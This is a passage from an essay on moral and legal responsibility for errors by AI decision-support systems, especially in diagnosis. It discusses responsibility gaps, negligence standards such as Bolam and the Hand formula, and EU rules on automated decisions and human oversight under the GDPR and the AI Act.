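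However, it isn't always reasonable to do what a system's answer seems to suggest, even when the answer is probably right. Lang and colleagues describe a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant. A system with a much better record is highly confident that it is benign, so he defers and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. They consider the objection that he deferred too quickly, and reply that he knew the system was more accurate and had no way to find out why its answer differed from his.

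But he didn't need to know who was right to recommend a biopsy. On the same assumptions as for the brain scans, there is a 31% chance that the tumour is malignant. Even if he accepted that the system was probably right, he could still be to blame for skipping the biopsy.

The system's high confidence might make a difference. Suppose that only 1% of tumours are malignant when it is this confident, and that the doctor's own suspicion raises the probability to about 4%. If the threshold for a biopsy is 5%, he is right not to recommend one. About four in every hundred such patients will then have an untreated cancer even though nobody who treated them acted unreasonably, which makes this a much better example of a responsibility gap.

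Even then, people chose, tested and installed the system. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, thinks that the gap disappears once people examine the possibilities carefully. As Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, there is no gap if people can trace the harm to a human who is responsible for it. If they can't, and the machine isn't the kind of thing that can be responsible either, then nobody is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one, so there is still no gap.

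The argument works well for lightning, because people who want to blame someone for a lightning strike are mistaken. It is less satisfying when a company sold the system and a hospital saved money by using it. The patient's family may accept that nobody could have prevented this particular error and still want to know why the hospital accepted a system that makes such errors.

Lang and colleagues reply to critics who place all the responsibility on whoever used or programmed the system. They argue that causing harm isn't enough to deserve blame for it, and that many people contribute to what an AI system does. They also object to the defence that a system has met an accepted standard, much as a factory may deliver batches with up to 2.5% defective goods. This defence, they say, assumes what it needs to prove, which is that allowing that many errors is morally acceptable. A published error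 rate does show, though, that someone made a choice about that rate.

Kiener thinks AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear but occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole accident, because a person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are responsible too.

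This doesn't close the culpability gap, because Kiener is writing about who must answer, not who deserves blame. Carol and Dan could both give honest, adequate answers that leave nobody at fault. In much of the disagreement about gaps, one side denies that anyone is to blame and the other insists that someone is responsible in a weaker sense. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the debate repeats older disputes about responsibility, including one about how much weight to give attitudes such as resentment. Some philosophers would rather ask which concept of responsibility is most worth having, and then use that one.

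When an AI system misreads a patient's scan, it may be that nobody could have foreseen that particular error. But the developers and the hospital could know roughly how often the system would misread scans, and they controlled many things that affect that rate, such as which patients they tested it on, where they set the threshold for flagging a scan, and whether anyone kept checking its results. If they could easily have made the system safer and didn't, they are to blame for the extra errors, even though nobody can tell which patients those errors harmed. If they took every reasonable precaution, nobody may be to blame for the remaining errors.

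Lang and colleagues propose that people volunteer to take responsibility for those errors. Clinicians and hospitals would explain decisions to patients and make amends for past harm, while developers would try to anticipate mistakes and stop them from happening again. All of them chose to build or use a system knowing that they wouldn't understand its errors, so Lang and colleagues think refusing would be wrong, although not blameworthy. This gives patients only weak protection, because on this account a company can't be blamed for refusing.

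Opacity also makes it harder to keep a mistake from recurring. After a 12-year-old boy it had sent home died of sepsis in 2012, a New York hospital added checks before discharging patients. Lang and colleagues think the hospital owed this to the boy and his family as well as to future patients. If an opaque system makes a similar mistake, its developers can't find the faulty step and correct it. They can retrain the system and test it on similar cases, but they may not be able to promise the family that it won't happen again.

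### Whether a gap is sometimes welcome

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap when they face tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and someone is wronged whatever the decision. A doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both, may feel guilty whichever she saves, and other people may punish her for not choosing as they would have. If she handed the choice to a colleague, the colleague would bear the distress, but a machine would feel none. Danaher says people get this benefit only if they accept that nobody is responsible for the machine's choice and stop trying to trace it back to someone.

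He limits the argument to tragic choices in which people are confident that the system is reliable and takes the competing moral considerations into account. He also warns that people who delegate too much could lose their capacity for moral judgement.

These limits exclude the radiologist's flag, because she is uncertain about a fact, whether the patient has a bleed, and her obligations to him don't conflict. Ranking patients for kidneys is much closer to the kind of case Danaher means. But an opaque system has difficulty meeting his condition there, because the hospital needs some way to tell that the ranking reflects need and fairness and not something irrelevant.

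The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation reduces responsibility at all. If hospital managers let a machine divide up their budget and the result is bad, they are as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice that follows is not, and compares it with Raz's arbitrator, whose ruling is separate from the parties' decision to consult him. An important difference is that an arbitrator can answer for his ruling. If he made it while drunk, the parties could blame him. When the managers delegate to a machine, they leave no one who can answer for the choice itself.

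Other defenders of responsibility gaps rely on the technology's benefits. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse with no one to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They would accept AI on similar terms, provided that the risk is as low as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that engineers have settled standards for a safe bridge, while people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI.

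### Blame in the wrong place

People can blame someone even when no one deserves it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage that followed. The accidents included Three Mile Island, an Air France crash and a death involving an Uber test car. Elish argues that people may wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had only limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The Observer's *Moral crumple zones* describes how the nuclear plant's operators, the pilots and the Uber car's safety driver all ended up in this role.

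An endocrinologist who judges a thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, when an AI tool flags it as probably cancer, is under the same pressure as the radiologist. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) argues that requiring a doctor to approve every AI output, as is commonly recommended, moves responsibility for the system's safety from its developers to doctors who are already short of time and can't reliably catch its errors.

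The comparison with accidents is inexact because a doctor can often order another test, while a safety driver may have only a second or two to react. But the extra time doesn't help the doctor much if she has no way to tell whether the flag is wrong. In that case, her approval adds a person to blame without making the patient any safer.

Institutions can also use a system to hide their own responsibility. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, use the term "agency laundering" for cases where someone obscures their part in a decision by handing it to another entity, here an algorithm. Danaher retells their main example, from a 2019 paper. Facebook's advertising system had made it possible to target antisemitic advertisements. The company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility, citing the complexity of the algorithm. Yet Facebook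 controlled how it used the algorithm, saved the cost of having people approve the categories and made money from the advertisements.

Public officials can also blame an algorithm for decisions they made themselves. Rubel and colleagues describe how schools in Washington, D.C. scored teachers with an algorithm called IMPACT, partly on the basis of pupils' test results. The schools fired roughly the bottom 2% of teachers in 2010 and roughly the bottom 5% in 2011. The American Statistical Association has warned that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in pupils' scores, and that rankings of this kind are unstable. The algorithm could rank teachers, but officials had to decide whether to trust the ranking and how many teachers to fire. An official who told a teacher that she lost her job because of the algorithm would be leaving out both decisions.

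This is different from a true responsibility gap, because the officials had the relevant knowledge and control. Opacity makes the two easy to confuse. Even if nobody knows why the system gave someone a particular score, that doesn't explain why the schools used the score to fire people.

### Owning a decision that one could not refuse

The doctors Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, writing in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2026, want clinicians to keep responsibility for treatment however accurate AI becomes. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). But they think choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Guidelines and trials often don't fit patients with several illnesses or unusual goals, so a good doctor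 will sometimes depart from the technically correct answer, and someone has to be accountable for that decision. They say a clinician owns a decision only if she "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome".

Some people expect a person who must answer for the result to weigh the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. That is probably true, but being accountable can also lead doctors to practice defensive medicine. Having a stake in the result helps only if the doctor's interests roughly match the patient's.

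Others doubt that doctors should keep this role. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an August 2026 article in *JAMA* by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that AI working alone could outperform both doctors and doctors who use AI, so keeping a human involved might make care worse. If they are right about some task, a doctor who insists on keeping it harms her patients to give them someone to hold responsible. Few patients would want that, and a hospital could take responsibility for the system instead.

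Parsons and Rodman's proposal also raises the question of whose decision it is. If the system is so good that no reasonable doctor would reject its answer, it isn't clear in what sense a doctor who accepts it has made a decision.

Having only one reasonable option doesn't by itself take a decision away from someone. A doctor who finds clear evidence of bacterial meningitis can't reasonably withhold antibiotics, but giving them is still her decision, and she can explain why she made it. A person may even be responsible for an act when he had no alternative. Kiener retells an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a neuroscientist stands ready to interfere with a man's brain if he shows any sign of not performing a certain act. The man performs it for his own reasons, so the neuroscientist never intervenes. The man couldn't have avoided the act, but Kiener and Frankfurt both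 think he is responsible for it because it came from his own motives.

By this standard, the radiologist and her colleagues can be responsible for part of what happens to the patient on the blood thinner. They didn't use the scan to work out the 69% chance of a bleed, and they can defend that figure only by citing the system's record. But they can decide for themselves whether that chance justifies stopping the drug, given this patient's risk of a stroke and what he would want. If the drug is the only thing protecting him from a very likely stroke, they might reasonably continue it while accepting the estimate. Whether to stop the drug is their decision even if, for most patients, every sensible doctor would stop it.

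They would bear much less responsibility if the system only told them to stop the drug, without an estimate to weigh against the risk of a stroke. Doctors' skills matter too. According to epocrates, the American College of Physicians' 2026 ethics guidance treats the loss of these skills as an ethical problem, because patients suffer when a system makes a mistake that their doctor can no longer catch. A radiologist who has followed an AI system's flags for ten years may be unable to judge a scan without them, and her hospital will have contributed to that.

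A hospital can take the decision away from a doctor entirely, by forbidding her to override the system or by giving her too many scans to consider each one. If a patient is then harmed, she could still say she takes responsibility, and the family might appreciate hearing it. But she couldn't tell them why the hospital had ruled out a second opinion on the system's prediction, or what it knew about the system's errors at the time. The managers who set these conditions could explain this, so they should be the ones to meet the family.

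## Whether negligence law will require professionals to follow the system

If the family sues, the court must decide whether the radiologist was negligent, not whether she deserves blame. The family must show that, more likely than not, her work fell below the standard of care and this caused the harm. The standard of care is the conduct a court expects of a reasonably competent member of her profession. A doctor who tries hard but lacks skill can still be negligent. A wrong report doesn't prove negligence, because competent radiologists also miss bleeds. The court therefore needs to know what a competent radiologist would have done about the flag, and courts have traditionally looked to the profession for the answer.

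### Custom, and the power to reject it

The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Doctors gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and he was severely injured. Acceptable practice varied at the time, and the hospital won. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor isn't negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have done something else.

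On its own, this test would let a profession set its own standard. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), which concerned a child who died after doctors failed to intubate him, the House of Lords held that the professional opinion must also have a logical basis. The defendants still won, because the opinion supporting them was reasonable. But Berz (2026) notes in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that English courts have since used *Bolitho* to question doctors who didn't use available diagnostic technology. In one such case, even a small chance of serious harm made it indefensible not to refer a patient, which is the same reasoning behind setting a low decision threshold.

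American judges claimed a similar power in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the case from which Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau start in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*. A tug had sailed the Atlantic without a working radio and so missed the storm warnings. Some tugs carried one and others didn't, so the owners hadn't broken any general custom. Judge Learned Hand ruled against them anyway, because a suitable radio was cheap and a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

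Hand later proposed a test for such cases. A person is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose an AI system costs 20 dollars a scan and prevents one missed bleed in every 1,000 scans, and that a missed bleed causes 500,000 dollars of harm. If we ignore false alarms, the system prevents an average of 500 dollars of harm per scan, so a hospital that refused to pay 20 dollars for it would be negligent.

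American courts were slower to apply this reasoning to doctors. Many compared a doctor only with others in similar communities, and accepted customary practice as a defence. *Helling v. Carey* (1974) was an early exception. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, but the Supreme Court of Washington held that they should have, since the test was cheap and the disease could do great damage. Other courts did not follow *Helling* directly, but by 2009 almost half the states had moved to a standard of reasonable care that doesn't depend on what most doctors do.

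The standard of care can change quickly when a technology arrives. In 1910, a Washington court heard that doctors used X-rays only as a matter of extreme care, and declined to treat the failure to take one as clear negligence. In 1928, an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could establish negligence unless the doctor rebutted the claim. Automated defibrillators became standard for American first responders in 1988, about a decade after the first articles on their clinical use.

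Courts can also require a technology too soon. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths, cerebral palsy and intellectual disability. Later studies undermined that forecast, but Froomkin and colleagues report that verdicts against doctors continued. A court that required an AI system based on early trials could make the same mistake, and the requirement might remain even after later studies weakened the evidence for it.

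### Liability when standard care stays fixed

In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what custom would mean for doctors who receive advice from AI. Their table in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had eight scenarios, four of which end with no injury and therefore no liability. These are the other four:

| What the system recommends | What the doctor does | Probable legal result |
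| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard care, correctly | Rejects the advice | Liable |
| Standard care, incorrectly | Follows the advice | Not liable |
| Unusual care, correctly | Rejects the advice | Not liable |
| Unusual care, incorrectly | Follows the advice | Liable |

In each row, the doctor is liable if and only if she departed from standard care, so the AI system's advice makes no legal difference. Mock jurors are less consistent, since the advice affects their judgments. A doctor who wanted only to avoid lawsuits would follow the system when it agreed with ordinary practice and ignore it when it didn't, which would lose much of the benefit of a better predictor.

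The table is now mainly of historical interest because it treats standard care as fixed. It doesn't cover what happens when using the system, or doing what it recommends, becomes standard care. In a 2024 chapter that Berz quotes, Price and others left the extent of doctors' deference for "courts and other arenas" to settle.

### From a better record to a world without diagnosticians

Froomkin and colleagues, also in 2019, argue that the standard will change and that the change will eventually harm patients. They assume a system will one day be measurably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis. To keep the comparison simple, they suppose it gives fewer false positives without giving more false negatives, or the reverse.

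Once there is good evidence that a system predicts better than doctors, they argue, a doctor or hospital that doesn't use it will need a good excuse if a patient comes to harm. In states that apply ordinary negligence principles, the pressure to use the system will come as soon as the evidence is clear, unless the system is very expensive. In states that still defer to custom, it will come later, when enough specialists use the system. A rural clinic can't easily argue that it can't afford the system, because it could send its scans to one that runs elsewhere. Insurers and hospitals will then make their doctors use it.

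At first, the standard of care may require both a doctor and a system, because they make different mistakes. Hospitals will have to pay for both. As confidence in the system grows, they will save money by employing fewer doctors and giving each one more cases, until the doctors have time for only a basic check. The doctors will still be liable for errors they have no time to find. If the system alone becomes as accurate as the pair, using it without a doctor will meet the standard of care, and insurers and hospitals will have little reason to pay for the doctor. Students will then choose other specialties, and the supply of experts will shrink.

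The harm comes later, when the system needs new training data. Developers commonly train diagnostic systems on images that experts have labelled. If someone invents a sharper scanner, a radiologist who can recognise tumours in the old images will probably recognise them in the new ones, but a system may need a new set of labelled examples. By then, few people may be left who can label them. Sometimes the old system can supply the labels. For skin cancer, a clinic could photograph each patient with both the old and the new camera and attach the old system's diagnosis to the new picture. Doing the same with CT scans would expose many people to extra radiation.

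The problem would be worse if systems also chose the treatments. Suppose a system keeps mistaking one disease for another, so every patient with the first disease gets the treatment for the second. The records would contain no patients who received the right treatment, so nobody could see that it worked better, and developers would train the next system on the same records.

The legal part of this argument is stronger than the forecast about jobs. Even in 2019 the evidence on students was mixed. A survey at 17 Canadian medical schools found that fear of AI put many off radiology, but the share of American applicants choosing diagnostic radiology had just reached its highest level since 2010. Froomkin and colleagues accept that the data shortage would be less serious if future systems could learn from far fewer examples.

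### Keeping a doctor meaningfully involved

They propose that legislatures or courts define the standard of care as using the system with meaningful review by a doctor. A hospital could not then defend itself by showing that the system alone was more accurate. A doctor who overrode the system would not automatically fall below the standard, but she would have to show that her decision was appropriate if someone challenged it.

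Froomkin and colleagues prefer this to a rule under which overriding a system is malpractice only if it is grossly negligent. That rule would protect doctors who override well, but it would encourage too many bad overrides. Excusing doctors who don't use AI would be worse, because it would deprive patients of better diagnoses and do nothing about the financial pressure to replace doctors.

They admit that their remedy is expensive and that some patients might be unable to afford care that a cheaper system could have provided alone. The word "meaningful" is also vague, and they leave courts to decide how much review is enough.

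It may also produce less useful data than they hope. As they point out, a system can learn from a doctor's disagreement only when the doctor is right. If the system is right in 90% of cases, the doctor is right in 80%, and their errors are independent, only the doctor is right in 80 of every 1,000 cases. If the system improves to 99%, that number falls to 8, and only the system is right in another 198. Somebody then has to find the 8 useful corrections among 206 disagreements, and the other 198 could harm patients if the doctor's view prevailed.

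Froomkin and colleagues also consider a tax on AI diagnosis to fund a small group of expert radiologists, who would monitor the systems and label new data. This seems to me a better answer to the data problem, because the experts could label a sample of scans without deciding those patients' treatment. Today's patients wouldn't have to accept worse diagnoses to preserve the experts' skills.

### Berz's conditions

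Berz, writing about English law, argues that a system's better average accuracy creates no duty to use it or follow it. One of her reasons is that good test results may not hold up in hospitals, and she cites a study in which AI models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. But she would resist the duty even if a system really were better than doctors, because negligence depends on what a person could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances.

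Berz therefore wants transparency at two stages. Before a hospital adopts a system, its doctors should know what the system is for, where its training data came from and how well it performs. Berz calls this pre-deployment transparency. Post-deployment interpretability means that a doctor should be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system made each recommendation for a particular patient. The doctor doesn't need to follow the whole algorithm. A useful display might show which features raised the patient's risk estimate, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether the patient is unlike the people in the training data.

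Berz also wants an institution to endorse the system, because individual doctors can't assess its statistics. In England, this could be the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments and devices work well enough to justify their cost. A NICE recommendation counts under *Bolam* as evidence of what responsible doctors do, whereas regulatory approval makes it lawful to sell a device. A doctor who departs from NICE guidance isn't automatically negligent, but a court will expect an explanation.

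Berz thinks doctors should normally use a system if regulators have approved it, NICE has endorsed it and its makers have disclosed enough about it. Good reasons for not using it include the patient's refusal or a condition the system wasn't designed for, but unease isn't enough. The history of defibrillators fits this account well, since they became standard once an American Heart Association working group endorsed them.

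The condition about individual answers is harder to defend. Berz suggests that doctors could meet it with tools such as LIME, SHAP and maps that highlight the part of an image that most influenced the system. But LIME and SHAP can misrepresent how a system works, as Steve's loan application showed. If any plausible explanation meets the condition, a poor one could create a legal duty to follow the system. But if the explanation must show how the system actually reached its answer, doctors may never have a duty to follow the most complex systems, however accurate they are.

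The system gives the radiologist a flag with no explanation, so on Berz's account the radiologist has no duty to follow it. But if there is a 69% chance of a bleed and another scan would do little harm, a court could find her negligent for reporting a clear scan without ordering another, and it wouldn't have to decide that she should have believed the flag. Berz also says that when the consequences are grave, the lack of a discernible reason for a system's answer may create a duty to investigate further. In many hospitals that duty would matter more than a duty to defer, because a doctor who is unsure can usually order another test.

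### Population statistics and a single patient

These conditions reflect an old legal worry about using facts about groups to decide what happened to one person. In *XYZ v Schering Health Care* (2002), an English court considered whether contraceptive pills had caused the claimants' cardiovascular injuries, and whether showing that the pills doubled the risk would be enough. If 10 in every 100,000 women would have a blood clot anyway, and 25 in every 100,000 who take a pill have one, the pill accounts for 15 of the 25 clots among its users. The chance that it caused any one of them is therefore 60%, which is more likely than not. If the pill less than doubles the risk, the chance is below half.

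Judges have been wary of such reasoning. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a case about the asbestos-related cancer mesothelioma, Lord Phillips thought that figures linking exposure to disease were an unsatisfactory basis for finding causation while science couldn't explain how the disease arises. Berz argues that a system's accuracy figures are similarly remote from the individual case. To prove that a doctor should have deferred, a claimant would need to show that the system was better than that doctor for that patient, not just better than doctors in general.

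This argument confuses causation with breach of the standard of care, and a claimant has to prove both. Group statistics may well be weak evidence of causation, which concerns what happened to one patient. But the standard of care depends on what was reasonable before anyone knew the result, when people usually have only probabilities to go on. The owners of the *T.J. Hooper* could not have known which voyage would meet a storm, and the doctors in *Helling* could not have known which young patient had glaucoma, but the courts still held that they should have taken the precaution.

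Comparing the system with the individual doctor is also awkward, because the standard of care is objective. A weak radiologist can't excuse a mistake by showing that she is usually wrong. An excellent one might reasonably argue that the system is no better than she is, but she would need evidence, such as a record comparing her readings with later scans.

Berz's argument about minorities is stronger. A system can be better for most patients and worse for a few, as it was for the children in the earlier example. If doctors had to follow it for everyone, those few would get worse care so that patients did better on average. She adds that if doctors know a system performs worse for a particular group, they may have to tell patients in that group before using it.

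Causation is difficult to prove when the radiologist never consulted the system, because the family must show that the system would probably have found the bleed. Out of 100 cases, the radiologist is wrong in 20 and the system in 10. If their errors are independent, the system would have been right in 18 of her 20 errors, or 90%. But if all 10 of the system's errors are in cases she also got wrong, it would have been right in only 10 of her 20. That is 50%, which falls short of "more likely than not", so the family could lose even though the system's overall accuracy is ten percentage points higher than hers.

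Running the system on the stored scan may be a much better way to find out, but this works only if someone has kept the version the hospital could have used at the time. Froomkin and colleagues note that if the system draws on a constantly changing medical database, a claimant would need an exact copy of the database from that day.

### When the records are missing

Hospitals and vendors control most of this evidence, and the family has little else to examine because the system is opaque. The family could argue that such an accident wouldn't normally happen without negligence. English courts sometimes accept this argument when one party controlled whatever caused the accident, but Berz doubts it will often work here, because even a well-tested system makes mistakes and several organisations may share control of it.

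She thinks courts could instead draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party who should have kept it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to take compulsory noise measurements, so the Court of Appeal treated the worker's evidence more generously and the employer's more sceptically. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), by contrast, the court did not hold a missing call log against the defendant, because there was no duty to keep it.

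If a hospital had a duty to store the system's output and deleted it, a court might infer that the output included a flag. The family would still have to prove their case, but this would make it easier. Berz extends this to doctors' own reasoning. She wants doctors to record how they interpreted an answer and why they accepted, changed or rejected it, since otherwise a court can only guess. She aims to stop anyone who relies on an opaque system from using its opacity as a defence.

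An adverse inference is a good response to deleted records, but not to a system's opacity. If a hospital has kept every output and still can't say why the system flagged a scan, it hasn't withheld anything, because that information never existed.

### Three possible duties

A doctor could have a duty to use a system but no duty to follow it. She could also have a duty to record her reasons, with or without the other two duties. The two articles disagree most about the duties to use and to follow.

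| Possible duty | Froomkin and colleagues | Berz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the system | Yes, once it is demonstrably better, unless the cost is very high | Only if regulators have approved it, an institution has endorsed it, and doctors know its purpose, data and limits |
| Follow its answer | In practice nearly always under current law, because overriding it is a "terrible malpractice risk"; their remedy would leave more room for judgment | Only if the doctor can also understand the answer in clinical terms, and even then she may depart from it for good reasons |
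| Record why she didn't | Not a separate part of their remedy, but she would have to show that her override was appropriate | Yes, and a court may hold missing records against her or her hospital |

Some of this disagreement arises because they consider different situations. Froomkin and colleagues imagine an American future in which the system has already been proved better. Berz writes about English doctors using current systems and leaves out generative AI, so her conditions don't directly cover a language model that suggests diagnoses. She also accepts that if doctors come to rely on a system routinely, using it may become part of ordinary competence, and the usual *Bolam* and *Bolitho* tests will apply.

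A duty to use the system seems likely to come first, because it requires only that doctors look at the system's answer, and a court can base it on the same comparison of costs and benefits as a duty to take an X-ray. A duty to follow the answer is harder to justify while some doctors have information the system lacks. A duty to record overrides would require a sentence or two for each one, and the record would help a court whichever article is right.

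Berz cites no judgment about a doctor who rejected an AI system's warning, and both articles base their arguments on cases about older technologies. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a 2023 wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The ruling it reports was about the developer, which escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Such licences make the duty to follow the system more important for doctors, since a vendor can market a system as accurate and still leave them responsible for relying on it.

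### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, wants legislators to change this. Its position was more modest in November 2023, when its board approved a set of AI principles. Medical Economics quotes the AMA as wanting doctors' liability to be limited and to follow "current legal approaches".

In October 2026, the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which a customer agrees to cover the vendor's losses if someone sues. Under such a clause, a hospital could have to pay for a fault in a product it bought.

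In November, the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose how well their products perform. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA thinks whoever required it should be responsible for the resulting errors.

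The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from this protection, but its argument about compulsory systems is good. A system might make a plausible recommendation based on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may be unable to check what information it used. A hospital that requires her to use the system can at least test it, negotiate with the vendor or choose another system.

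The protection could also make doctors more reluctant to override the system, because it would lower the legal risk of following it but not of overriding it. If the radiologist accepts a false alarm and the patient is injured as a result, the proposed law might protect her, because she used the product as intended and it was wrong. If she rejects a correct flag and the patient dies of a bleed, the law might not protect her, because it covers injuries caused by AI products and the product was right.

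Legislators could reduce this imbalance by also protecting a doctor who overrides a system for a good clinical reason and records that reason at the time. The radiologist who knew about the contrast dye would qualify, but one who simply saw nothing on the scan probably wouldn't.

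## What the law asks of human reviewers, explanations and producers

Protecting the radiologist's recorded overrides would remove one legal reason to defer, but she could still accept every flag without thinking. Negligence law usually doesn't apply to that until a patient is harmed. Other laws apply earlier, and many are based on the assumption that people are safer when a human reviews a system's recommendations. This assumption underlies parts of the European Union's data protection law and AI Act. An American court relied on a similar assumption when it allowed judges to see a secret risk score.

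### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

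An obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to have an employee sign off on a computer's answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA reported negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that lenders made the actual decisions.

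The CJEU held that the credit score could itself be the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. When a score plays such a "determining role", producing it counts as an automated decision, which is unlawful unless an exception applies. If the score didn't count as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain it, and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played that role in this case and whether an exception applied.

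After this ruling, a human reviewer's signature offers much less protection to a company that always does what the score suggests. But the ruling depends on how heavily people rely on a score, and they have most reason to rely on an accurate one. A bank that follows an excellent score nearly every time makes the score a regulated decision, which gives the bank an incentive to override it more often. The bank might avoid the rule by having staff approve some low-scoring applicants. If the staff chose those applicants as badly as most bail judges chose their overrides, the bank would make more bad loans without treating anyone more fairly.

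The reasoning may not be limited to credit. If a hospital's radiologists accepted nearly every AI flag, a patient might argue that the flag was the decision. If that argument succeeded, the hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, because the GDPR gives health data extra protection. An unconscious patient can't consent. A court could avoid this result by holding that doctors still choose the treatment, but the judgment doesn't settle the matter.

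The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22, which remains unchanged for now. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit, with human intervention a mere formality. A draft compromise among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and will now negotiate with the European Parliament.

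### What an explanation has to contain

People can't effectively contest an automated decision if they don't know what it was based on. The GDPR therefore entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the CJEU interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, by automated means, as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. According to the Austrian court, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

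That court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it had given the woman for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead said she has a right to an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The agency can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse, but the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data about her would have changed the result.

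Steve earned £20,000 and had £50,000 in savings when he applied for his loan. The bank could give him such an explanation by telling him that, with the same savings, it would have approved the loan if he had earned £26,000. It could find this out by rerunning the system with different incomes, without knowing how the system combines income and savings. The statement is true, and Steve could use it to argue that the bank had left out a bonus. But, like the explanation from LIME, it wouldn't have helped him foresee his second refusal.

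National courts will have to decide what the ruling requires when nobody can describe how a system works. If comparisons like Steve's are enough, lenders can keep using opaque systems. If lenders must state the principles a system really applied, they may have to give up the most complex ones, however accurate they are. The judgment allows courts to accept comparisons as sufficient for credit profiles but doesn't require them to.

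An agency that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests, rather than refuse to answer, according to Data Protection Report's *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025). As with missing hospital records, this review helps only if the information exists.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems even when a person makes the final decision. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems. An annex to the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as assessing creditworthiness or the risk that someone will reoffend. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of products that need independent safety checks under existing EU law. A bleed detector would normally belong to this second group because it is a medical device.

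Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the systems perform, and keep their logs for at least six months. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them and of the main elements of those decisions. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions in which a human reviewer played a real part.

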